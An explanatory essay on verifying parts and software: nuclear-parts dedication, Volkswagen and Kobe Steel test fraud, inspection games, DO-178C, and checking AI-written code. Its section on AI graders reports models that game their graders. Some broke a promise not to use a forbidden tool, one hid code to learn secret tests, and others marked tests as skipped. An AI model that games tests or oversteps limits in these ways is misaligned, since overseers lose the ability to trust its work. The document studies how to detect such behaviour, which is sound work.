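Toughness is the most difficult property to verify, because the test destroys the bracket. The buyer could cut up five brackets and rely on the results for the other 35, but only if all 40 form a uniform lot. Measuring the hardness and composition of every bracket would help check this. If 30 brackets have nearly the same hardness and ten are much harder, the buyer has at least two lots and must sample both. If all 40 match, the plates probably came from the same batch of steel. The welds could still differ, since a draught or a dirty nozzle may have spoiled only a few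 of them.

A bracket bent from a single plate would avoid this problem. Its toughness would depend mainly on the steel and the bending, so a few destructive tests and a check of every bracket could well be enough. For the welded version, engineers would have to decide whether the evidence about the welds gives reasonable assurance. EFCOG's *Procurement Engineering Task Team FAQ*, guidance from a group of US Energy Department contractors, advises basing the amount of checking on the likelihood and consequences of failure. A bracket that shares the load with three others therefore needs less evidence than one that holds the pipe alone.

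If the engineers are not satisfied, they cannot dedicate the welded brackets. The law excludes parts with a critical characteristic that can be verified only by inspection during manufacture. According to EPRI, a survey or source verification can sometimes supply the missing evidence, so the same design might have qualified if an inspector had watched the welding. The cheapest solution may be to run the cell for another night, with an inspector or a trustworthy recording, and keep a test weld from each batch.

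### How buyers have misused dedication

EPRI's first guideline, in 1988, defined critical characteristics as identifiable and measurable properties which showed "that the item received is the item specified", and it listed the part number as one of them. Some buyers took this to mean they could accept a part because it had the right number on it.

The NRC adopted a similar definition in 1991 and replaced it in 1995 with the present one, which ties critical characteristics to the safety function. Buyers should still check the part number, because a new number can mean the maker has changed the design, but they cannot rely on it alone. In 2017, the NRC recalled that its inspections in the early 1990s had also found weaknesses in plants' purchasing and dedication programmes.

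EPRI cites a 2011 NRC notice about organisations that changed their test methods and acceptance limits during testing without first revising the plan. Suppose the plan allows a hardness of up to 200 and a bracket measures 215. The engineer may have a good reason to raise the limit to 220, but someone who has just seen a part fail is in a poor position to judge that reason without a second person. EPRI therefore requires any change to go through the same review and approval as the original plan before anyone acts on it.

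When a dedicated part fails in service, the NRC tells its inspectors to check whether the buyer left an important characteristic off the list. They should then examine the records of other parts with similar uses and critical characteristics, since the same omission may have affected them.

### The characteristic nobody listed

A buyer can follow every step of dedication correctly and still accept a bad part if nobody identified the property that matters. EPRI's 2020 training slides list identifying critical characteristics as one of the method's challenges. Buyers often lack the maker's design information, and EPRI describes some items as a "black box" that the buyer has to investigate. The NRC noted in 2017 that buyers had run into difficulties when they tried to work out a design from the finished part.

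Checklists can prevent some omissions. EPRI's list of typical physical characteristics includes the amount of halogens, such as chlorine, that can leach out of a material. An engineer thinking only about the bracket's strength might overlook this. Even if the bracket is strong enough, chlorides from a cutting fluid could stay on it, reach a stainless-steel pipe and help to crack the pipe.

A robot may also get something wrong that human makers always got right. Suppose the people who used to weld these brackets never ended a weld at the corner, where the stress is highest. Nobody wrote this on the drawing because every welder in the shop knew it. The robot's software minimizes path length and ends every weld at the corner. Each weld is the right size and passes the load test, but years of vibration start a crack where it ends.

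A stable process would have protected the plant from this mistake even if nobody understood why, because when the same people keep making brackets the same way, properties that nobody listed tend to stay the same too. Dedication doesn't provide that protection because it checks only the listed properties. The NRC's rule for replacement parts partly accounts for this. A buyer can reuse an old list of critical characteristics for an identical part, but a newly made part counts as identical only if the maker has not changed the design, materials or manufacturing processes. Replacing welders with robots changes the process, so the engineers should reconsider the list even if the drawing is the same.

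The people accepting the brackets could start by comparing a few robot-made ones with old ones that served well, even on properties that seem unimportant. Side-by-side photographs of the welds might reveal that the robot ends them in a different place. They could also fix a bracket to a length of pipe and shake it for as many cycles as it would undergo in service. This test can expose a fault nobody predicted, as long as it reproduces the conditions that cause the failure.

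The danger is greater if the same brackets support both the main cooling line and its backup. In 1989, the NRC warned in a notice that inadequate dedication could lead to "common mode failure", in which a single fault disables several parts at once. A fault shared by the brackets could disable both cooling lines this way. Buying the backup line's brackets from a different maker that uses a different process would reduce this risk.

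The plant should also keep a few brackets from the batch in storage. If someone discovers the problem at the corner five years later, engineers can cut up the stored brackets, measure how quickly cracks grow from the stopping point, and calculate how long the installed ones are likely to last. They would also have to inspect the installed welds for cracks, because the stored brackets have not been through five years of vibration. With both kinds of evidence, the plant might be able to justify leaving the sound brackets in place until its next planned shutdown.

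## When the maker is optimised to pass the inspection

Most inspection statistics assume that defects arise without regard to where the inspector looks. Suppose a factory makes 100 brackets, 20 of them bad, and an inspector tests ten. If the bad brackets are spread randomly through the batch, the inspector has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. That chance falls to zero if the factory knows in advance which ten the inspector will test and makes sure those ten are good.

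### Error, selection and intent

A bad product can get past an inspector through honest error, selection or intent. Honest errors include a welder forgetting a run or a draught blowing away the gas that shields the weld. These errors don't depend on how the product will be inspected, so a random sample and a known detection rate give a fair estimate of how common they are.

Selection happens when a maker tries many methods and keeps whatever passes. Suppose an engineer tries 1,000 welding programs on a robot. Only 20 make good welds, and ultrasound detects 95 per cent of the 980 bad ones. All 20 good programs pass, but so do 49 bad ones, so a program that passes has a 71 per cent chance of being bad. If the job is harder and only two programs in 1,000 are good, the chance rises to 96 per cent. The engineer may honestly believe that the chosen program works. If the program has a fault that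 ultrasound can't detect, such as making the metal brittle, every bracket the robot welds with it will pass too.

Intent means knowing that a product falls short and arranging for it to pass anyway. A dishonest maker can also adapt when the inspector changes the test, whereas a search through welding programs would produce welds that pass the new test only if someone reran it with results from that test.

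### Volkswagen's test mode

In 2006, Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the United States, where much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take effect. According to the statement of facts in the company's US plea agreement, supervisors realised that they could not meet the new limits with a diesel that enough Americans would buy. Regulators tested cars on rollers, following published patterns of speed. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected those patterns and switched the car to a cleaner mode. On the road, the cars emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

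Some engineers objected that autumn. A supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012, engineers suspected that parts were failing because some cars stayed in test mode on the road. Two supervisors told them to destroy the document they had used to explain their suspicion. The company then made the software better at distinguishing a test from a drive, and told regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

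In *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for the US Congress, Yacobucci (2015) explains that neither Volkswagen's required tests of its cars in use nor the Environmental Protection Agency's own checks had indicated a problem. The agency tested only a few dozen vehicles a year, but testing a few thousand would probably not have exposed the problem either. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by measuring cars on the road. A BMW diesel in their study met its emissions targets, so the limit was technically achievable.

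Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. It agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, a total of about $7,300 per vehicle, not counting other settlements.

### Kobe Steel's altered test data

In October 2017, Kobe Steel, a large Japanese metal producer, admitted that it had falsely labelled about 4 per cent of a year's aluminium and copper shipments as meeting customers' specifications, according to Fortune (2017). The company confirmed in *Key Facts Revealed by the Independent Investigation Committee’s Investigation* (2018) that staff had changed test results and invented figures for products nobody had measured. One of the plants involved made castings and forgings for aircraft and trains.

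Kobe Steel's *Report on investigation into the causes* (2017) describes plants that accepted orders without properly checking whether they could meet the specifications. Depending on the plant, the people who entered test data could falsify them, or the production or quality assurance department could alter them later. Staff who had taken part in the falsification could move between making products and checking them, or be promoted.

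A safeguard at some plants made matters worse. These plants had set internal limits stricter than their customers' so that they would notice problems early, but they also banned shipment of anything that missed the internal limits, even if it satisfied the customer. As customers raised their demands, staff came to regard the internal limits as impossible to meet for some products and began to falsify the data.

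The fraud was deliberate, but selection probably shaped it. Kobe Steel suspects that some employees falsified data only within a range that would not bring complaints. Complaints had in effect replaced the specification as the test. A customer would complain quickly about a sheet that cracked in the press, but might not discover for years that a part had low fatigue strength.

An independent laboratory could have exposed Kobe Steel's false figures by retesting the metal, but repeating the official test on a Volkswagen would have confirmed the false result. Staff at both companies began cheating because of a requirement they thought they could not meet. Selecting designs by their test results is also most dangerous when good designs are rare. A certifier should therefore be more suspicious when a maker suddenly meets a limit that it and its competitors have long found difficult.

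### Forty planted changes in four chips

Many companies design computer chips and pay another firm to manufacture them. Someone at the factory could secretly add or replace parts of the circuit. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), a blind study of four real chips, tested whether inspectors could detect such changes.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test with two teams. The first made ten changes at random positions in each chip's design file, adding or replacing *cells*, the small blocks that carry out logical operations. The chips already existed, so the team altered the files, which creates the same kind of mismatch as altering the chips. The second team did not know what to look for or where. It removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the cells with an electron microscope, and used software to compare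 the images with the design files.

| Chip generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nanometres | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nanometres | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nanometres | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes (92.5 per cent). All three misses were replaced cells on the chip with the finest features, where they found only three of six. Puschner and colleagues expect better microscopes and software to improve that result.

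The study tests the search method well, but it placed the changes at random, which a saboteur would not do. Its detection rate is probably too high for changes made by someone who knows how the inspectors work. The method also needs a trustworthy drawing, because if the malicious change is already in the design, the chip will match the drawing.

Inspecting a chip destroys it, so a buyer can examine only a sample. But as with wall panels printed by the same software, examining one chip can reveal a lot about others made from the same masks, the stencils that carry the circuit's layout.

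### Making an inspection hard to prepare for

An inspector can choose the sample after production has finished. If the factory has to deliver all 100 brackets before anyone draws the ten numbers, it can't take special care over those ten. The inspector should also collect the brackets in person, or the factory may swap them. Choosing the sample late wouldn't have caught Volkswagen, because the software was in every car.

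If a product can detect when it is being tested, inspectors need a test that it won't recognise. In September 2015, EPA announced that it would add screening for software that detects emissions tests to its checks on cars. A regulator can keep the particular test secret while publishing the limit and the range of driving conditions it covers. This answers a maker's reasonable objection that nobody can design a car to meet a secret standard.

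A secret test becomes less reliable each time the maker learns whether a version passed. If the maker can submit 1,000 versions and see each result, a search can find one that passes without anyone knowing what the test is. The inspector should hold back some tests whose results never reach the people or software that improve the product. The inspector can reject a product that fails one of these tests, but the rejection reveals the result, so the test must be replaced before the next version is judged.

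Independent laboratories protect against altered data if they take their own samples and report directly to the buyer or regulator. Destructive checks help because they often measure the property that matters instead of a sign of it. A maker can polish a bracket until it looks good, but the bracket must be tough to absorb a required amount of energy before it breaks. Destructive checks of this kind are also the best protection against selection, since fewer bad methods can pass them.

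### How often does the inspector need to look?

Inspecting everything is expensive, so regulators rely partly on the threat of a penalty. An *inspection game* models this threat mathematically. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) assumes that the inspected side would break the rules strategically, and describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces that side to obey them.

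Suppose a factory can save $2,000 on a batch of brackets by skipping the heat treatment. An inspection costs $500 and always reveals a skipped treatment. If the factory is caught, it pays a $40,000 penalty, and catching the bad batch is worth $25,000 to the inspector. Each box shows what the two sides gain or lose compared with a heat-treated batch that nobody inspects.

| | Inspection | No inspection |
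|---|---|---|
| Factory treats the batch | Factory $0, inspector −$500 | Factory $0, inspector $0 |
| Factory skips treatment | Factory −$38,000, inspector +$24,500 | Factory +$2,000, inspector $0 |

The only stable outcome is for the factory and the inspector both to choose at random. If the inspector always came, the factory would be honest and the inspections would waste money, but if the inspector stopped coming, the factory would cheat. If the inspector checks a share *y* of batches, the factory's average gain from cheating is 2,000 − 40,000*y*, which is zero when *y* is 5 per cent. If the factory cheats on a share *x*, the inspector's average gain from a visit is 25,000*x* − 500, which is zero when *x* is 2 per cent.

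*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that the rate of cheating depends entirely on the inspector's gains and losses, and the rate of inspection entirely on those of the party being inspected. Doubling the penalty would therefore leave cheating at 2 per cent and only let the inspector halve the number of visits.

An inspector can do better by making a binding commitment to a random inspection plan. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that, in a related game with a limited number of inspections, this commitment leads the other side to obey the rules while inspections remain. In the bracket example, the inspector could publicly commit to checking 6 per cent of batches, chosen at random after production. Cheating would then cost the factory an average of $400 a batch, while the inspections would cost $30 a batch.

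If inspections reveal only 60 per cent of skipped treatments, the inspector must check more than 8.3 per cent of batches. If they reveal none, as when Volkswagen's cars took the official test, no number of inspections is enough. A factory that would go bankrupt after paying $10,000 has less to lose, so the inspector would have to check more than 20 per cent of batches.

### AI systems that follow their grader

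In reinforcement learning, an AI model tries many answers, an automated grader scores them, and training deliberately selects for high-scoring behaviour. The resulting model may do the task well, or it may do whatever the grader rewards. These two kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards good work.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model is following its grader or its users and developer. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and that users or OpenAI's leaders preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If the copies' code differed in the way the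 grader supposedly wanted, the model was following the grader.

Later versions sided with the grader more often. In another test, a model promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, according to the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The pattern also appeared in a test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

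To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it always correctly identified which of these a model had been trained to please. But the strength of the trend in o3 varied between tests, and the results apply only to the kinds of task the researchers tried. Safety training might also have changed the behaviour.

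Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by the research organisation METR. In that evaluation, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

A model can also cheat without having a concept of a grader. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult software tests as "skip". Selection can produce this behaviour, just as it produced the bad welding programs. A model that changes its behaviour according to what it has learned about the grader comes closer to cheating intentionally, although the experiment does not establish its ultimate goal. An inspector can check whether the work gets worse when the machine has reason to expect no inspection, without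 settling what that goal is.

### From code to a machine that builds

These results don't apply to a printer that runs fixed settings, because it can't respond to an inspector, though those settings may have been chosen partly because their output passed inspection. The risk is greater with a controller trained on inspection scores, which could learn to make flaws that the instrument misses even if it has no representation of the inspector. The o3 results are most relevant to a factory where a language model plans the work, reads the inspection schedule and writes the log.

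Physical production may slow selection, because a metal printer may need days to make one part, while software can attempt a coding task thousands of times in a day. Training in a simulator is faster, but the controller may then learn to exploit errors in the simulated inspection. A test on real parts would catch some of this behaviour, provided nobody used its results for training.

A fine gives the factory's owner a reason to check the controller, but it affects the controller only if the training score includes the fine. Even then, if inspectors check 6 per cent of batches, a controller that skips the heat treatment 20 times in a row has a 29 per cent chance of never being inspected. Training on so few batches could reinforce the skipping. The owner could inspect much more often during training, but a controller that can tell training from ordinary production might still behave differently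 later.

Nobody appears to have published a physical counterpart to the o3 experiment. A simple version would need 60 parts made to the same drawing. The job file would state that 30 were going to a laboratory and 30 straight to a customer, and the researchers would cut up all 60. If they found one flawed part in the first group and ten in the second, a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

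Even this experiment could fail with a capable language model, which might treat the label as a test. Højmark and colleagues used training documents instead of written instructions partly for this reason. A factory could instead change its real inspection schedule without telling the controller, then compare parts made before and after the controller could have learned of the change.

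## Checking AI-written code without having seen it written

Much of the evidence about AI systems that follow their graders comes from programming, where the finished product is easier to examine than a weld. An inspector can read every line of a program, run it repeatedly without wearing it out, and copy it exactly, so programming is not a special process in the way welding is. Programs are still hard to check because they may have to handle so many different situations. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and it may fail on only one.

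Aviation authorities faced this difficulty decades ago with human programmers. They concluded that testing the finished software was not enough, so they also look for evidence of how developers produced and checked it.

### What DO-178C requires

The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA developed with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, dates the standard's first version to 1982. The standard sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. A malfunction in level A software could be catastrophic, and level E software has no objectives to meet.

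For the other levels, DO-178C sets out objectives, activities that can meet them, and the evidence that a company has met them, according to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). A company may propose another method, but if it chooses DO-178C, it should meet every objective for the software's level.

In outline, the developer writes requirements, links them to the code that implements them, and tests the code against them. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do some of the checking. The developer also measures which parts of the code the tests ran. Suppose an engine's thrust reverser may open only if the aircraft's altitude reads zero and either the wheels are turning or the landing gear is compressed. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the decision by itself. Four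 well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations are enough.

If the tests of the requirements never run some code, the developer has to find out why that code is there. This check is useful for AI-written code because an agent may add a feature that nobody requested.

Most of this evidence does not require anyone to have watched the code being written. If the requirements exist, engineers can review code with no history, trace it to them, and test it. Without the author's explanation of why the code was written that way, the review can be much slower.

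Holloway and Graydon tried to write out the argument that connects DO-178C's activities with safe software. They found it hard to tell why the activities support that conclusion. The argument also relies on system requirements from outside the software process and on the integrity of the records. A false review record would weaken it, just as false inspection reports weakened the case for the steel in the Harmon Hotel.

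### Three billion hours of testing

The usual target for an aircraft system is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that the official target leaves out software faults, but they argue that software should not be exempt when engineers quantify other risks. The target is not excessive, because if 1,000 aircraft had a system that only just met it, there would be about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

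The rule of three for samples without defects also applies to hours of testing, if failures occur at a constant rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion hours, a tester needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would need about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a target ten times stricter, of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Ten copies of a system that met this target would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before one failed.

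Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what someone with no prior opinion of a program should believe after it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

P(another *t* hours without failure) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of completing another 1,000, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of completing another million. Anyone confident that it will run for a million hours must have been almost as confident before the test.

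Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones are rarer. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment with a program whose chance of failing on each input had dropped to 0.08 per cent after six fixes. They estimated that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the count of failure-free hours should restart after each fix.

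Engineers can shorten the test of a physical part by making it harsher, because a bracket that holds 15 kilonewtons will normally hold 10. Software has no general equivalent of load, so a program that works at altitudes of 10,000 and 12,000 metres can still fail at 11,000.

Computing is much cheaper than it was in 1993. A data centre that ran a million copies of a program at 100 times normal speed would complete three billion hours of flight in 30 hours. But the statistics hold only if the test inputs resemble real use, as Littlewood and Strigini stress. If the simulator's designers never thought of ice blocking two sensors at once, three billion simulated hours will not include that failure. Every test also needs some way to determine the right answer. Butler and Finelli accept that very slow systems are an exception. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of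 a second, testing to their target would take about 16 days.

Some designers have two teams write the same program separately, hoping that the two versions won't fail together. In experiments, this improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because inputs that are difficult for one team are often difficult for the other. Two agents running on the same AI model would probably share even more mistakes.

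### Does evidence about development fill the gap?

These arguments show that testing is insufficient, but not that DO-178C provides the missing assurance. Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical about process evidence too. Suppose a development method has produced ten very reliable programs in ten attempts. Under the same assumption of no prior opinion, the chance that the next program will be as reliable is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92 per cent. That is far too low for a flight control system, and few companies have even established that their earlier programs were reliable enough.

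DO-178C offers no formula for turning this evidence into a failure rate. According to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods for predicting reliability from measurements of development did not give trustworthy results. The standard helps developers find faults that tests might miss, but a certifier who accepts the result still relies on engineering judgement.

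An AI agent makes that judgement harder. A company's experience with its human programmers is little help in assessing an agent it adopted last month, and a new version of the agent may make different mistakes.

### When a coding agent needs qualification

Aviation already has a rule for software tools that help produce other software. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group, gives the compiler as an example. A compiler turns source code into processor instructions and could easily introduce an error, but it usually needs no qualification because engineers test the resulting program.

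There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs). TQL-1, the strictest, has 76 objectives and applies to tools that can put errors into level A software. Most tools can miss an error but cannot insert one, so they are at TQL-5, which has only 14 objectives and requires no evidence about the tool's development.

The table applies these rules to an AI agent on a level A project.

| Agent's task | What people do with the output | Qualification |
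|---|---|---|
| Write code | Review and test it against their own requirements | None |
| Write code | Use it without verifying it | TQL-1 |
| Review or test code | Confirm its findings independently | None |
| Review or test code | Rely on its verdict | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the verdict also justifies reducing other work |

The first row describes the most practical route for an agent. Qualifying an agent at TQL-1 would be very difficult, because engineers cannot trace a neural network's weights to written requirements the way they can trace ordinary code, and because the supplier may replace the model every few months.

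The code must be verified independently of the agent that wrote it. Suppose a requirement limits an aircraft's descent to 1,500 feet per minute, and the agent reads the figure as metres per minute. If the same agent writes the tests, it may repeat the mistake, and the code will pass them all. A second copy of the agent could misread the requirement in the same way. An engineer should therefore write or check the tests, and keep some of them where the agent cannot read or change them.

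TQL-5 may be too lenient for an AI reviewer. The level suits a tool that performs one narrow check predictably, such as recording which lines of code a test has run. A language model's verdict can change with the wording of a comment in the code. A company that relies on such a reviewer should at least plant known faults in realistic code and measure how many the reviewer finds, as engineers test weld inspectors on welds with known flaws.

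### The positions of the FAA and EASA

Both agencies apply existing principles to AI in development. EASA (2026) proposed in a September conference paper that AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If people rely on an output without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* holds companies responsible for their products and their evidence of compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". A company therefore can't blame an agent for a faulty program or an invented test result. The FAA also gave high priority to research into using language models to write software, test it and trace requirements. It thought the models might do this work more reliably than people, but warned that they can invent material.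 It planned a policy asking applicants to disclose AI used in their systems or to prepare their documents, and to discuss it with the agency early. Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, reports that the FAA's administrator named certification projects as a possible use of AI within the agency.

In November 2025, EASA also proposed general requirements for AI systems that assist people or work with them, which it plans to adapt to each area of aviation. The proposal covers machine learning and will extend to generative AI later, Unmanned Airspace reports. Ordinary code that an AI system wrote beforehand is a separate problem. By September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to public comments on the proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

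A standard for coding agents may come from outside aviation. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, describes ISO 22440, a draft international standard with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The presentation also lists ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and American aviation standard, for publication at the end of 2026.

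### Judging the program instead of its history

Critics of process-based rules would let developers work however they like, provided they show directly that the program has the properties that matter. The FAA, NASA and industry have explored this approach in a proposal called the Overarching Properties, which has three parts:

- *Intent* means that the written description of what the system should do matches what people need.
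- *Correctness* means that the system does what the description requires under foreseeable conditions.
- *Innocuity* means that anything in the system beyond the description has no unacceptable effect.

For example, the description of software that warns pilots about low fuel might require a warning when 30 minutes of fuel remain. Intent fails if pilots need 45 minutes to reach an airport, correctness fails if the warning comes when only 20 minutes remain, and innocuity fails if a leftover diagnostic mode can silence the warning.

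This approach suits code with an unknown history, because none of the three properties refers to who wrote it. But establishing intent takes more than examining the program, because someone has to compare the description with what pilots need. The certifier also has to judge a new argument for each product, which takes more skill than checking whether a company has met a familiar list of objectives. The FAA considers the approach promising where traditional methods do not fit, but still treats it as research in its roadmap.

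Formal verification is the strongest way to establish correctness. An engineer writes a specification in mathematical language, and a person or a machine constructs a proof that the code meets it for every possible input. A program called a proof checker then confirms each step. The FAA recognises a supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, so developers can use proofs within the existing certification system.

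The main obstacle to proving that code meets its specification has been the amount of work required. In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) needed roughly 20 person-years to do this for about 8,700 lines of operating-system code. AI systems that now write machine-checked proofs in mathematics could greatly reduce that work.

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how to accept a program from a stranger. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may not read memory outside its own area. The author sends the code with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's software derives from the code what must be true for the policy to hold, then checks that the proof establishes it. If someone changes the code on the way, the old proof will usually fail. If the proof still passes, the changed code also obeys the policy.

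The recipient has to trust the checking software and the computer, but not the code's author. This works well for code written by an AI agent because the checker can be a small program that stays the same when the agent changes, though it would need qualification under the tool rule if nobody verified its verdicts. However, the proof covers only the policy, so a program that never reads forbidden memory can still calculate the wrong altitude.

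### A sorting program with a perfect proof

Suppose a company asks an agent for a program that sorts a list of numbers, along with a proof that the program meets its specification. An engineer writes the specification, which requires that no number in the output be larger than any number after it.

The engineer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and the agent delivers a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. The proof that the output is in order is short and valid, because an empty list has no pair of numbers that could be in the wrong order.

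Repairing the specification takes some care, as the table shows for the list 3, 1, 2, 2.

| Specification | A program that meets it | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Returns nothing | (empty) |
| It also has the same length as the input | Returns only zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains only numbers from the input | Repeats the smallest number | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| It is in order, and each number appears as often as in the input | Sorts the list | 1, 2, 2, 3 |

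The last specification fully determines the output for a list of numbers, but it sets no limit on time or memory. If the items were customer records sorted by surname, it also would not determine the order of two customers called Smith.

An honest programmer would probably have sorted the list under any of these specifications, because the word "sort" implies the missing requirement. That protection is lost when training rewards an agent for code with a valid proof, since returning an empty list is the easiest way to earn the reward. The agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone.

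Running the program once on 3, 1, 2, 2 would have exposed the fault. The proof covers every input but checks only the written property. A certifier should also test the program, because even a single input lets them compare the whole output with what the engineer wanted. It also helps to write a few deliberately bad programs and see whether the specification rejects them.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. A proof about braking software may assume that a sensor reports the wheel's speed correctly, so it doesn't cover the case where mud on the sensor makes the reading wrong. DO-178C has a similar weakness because it takes the system requirements from elsewhere.

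### From source code to the program that runs

Reviewers may approve the source code, but customers usually run a *binary*, the file of processor instructions that a compiler makes from that code. Someone could swap the binary or alter it during compilation.

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. Developers have to keep details that vary between builds, such as the time of compilation, out of the binary. Three independent organisations can then compile the source and compare their binaries with the supplier's to detect tampering that affected only the supplier's build.

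Signed provenance is a digitally signed statement from the system that built the binary. It typically gives the hashes of the source and the binary, the builder's identity, and the build instructions. A customer can confirm that the statement is unaltered and belongs to this file. Unlike a release certificate for a bag of washers, the statement identifies its product exactly, because any change to the binary changes its hash.

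Neither method shows that the source code is good. If an agent wrote a program that just returns an empty list, ten organisations can still reproduce the binary exactly and sign it. In March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund found a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. One of the project's maintainers had put it into the official release, so a valid signature from that maintainer gave no protection.

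The compiler can also be at fault. Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes a compiler that secretly adds a back door to a login program and copies this behavior into new versions of itself. The source code of both programs looks clean, and everyone who builds with that compiler gets the same compromised binary. Using a second compiler of different origin can expose this, for the same reason that a second inspection works best if it relies on different physics.

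The record is usually weakest for the steps before the source code exists. An engineer may submit an agent's work under their own name, and running the agent again will often produce different code. A company can record the model's version, its instructions and the person who approved the result. This would make recalls possible, though it would not make the code correct. If engineers discovered that one version of a model often mishandled leap years, they could find and recheck the code it had written.

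### Where practice stands in 2026

Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026). Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it themselves. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If reviewing a day's code took one hour in 2024, reviewing it equally carefully would now take more than 45 hours. Human review therefore can't remain the main check unless engineers review selectively or machines do much of the reviewing.

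*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervised Claude, and the port of about 535,000 lines took 11 days. Reading the original alone at 200 lines an hour would take about a year and a half of full-time work, so line-by-line reading could not have been the main check.

A port is easier to check than a new program because engineers can give the old and new versions the same input and compare the results. Bun's tests are largely in JavaScript and TypeScript, so they work whether Bun itself is written in Zig or Rust. Rust's compiler also rejects many memory errors, except in sections marked unsafe. These checks make an 11-day port more credible than 535,000 lines of new code would be. But a faithful port preserves the original's mistakes, and the comparison covers only the inputs someone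 tried.

Tests are less reliable for checking new code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects, with hidden tests to check whether an AI system's repair works. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A test can do this by requiring a function name that the task never mentioned. These tests had the opposite fault from the sorting specification, which was loose enough to accept a useless program. Training a model against them could teach it to guess the tests' peculiarities instead of repairing the software.

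FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition (2026) launched in October, grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. The maintainer decides what goes into the software and can reject code that passes every test if it is hard to understand or alters something unrelated. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in the comparison Anthropic (2026) published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

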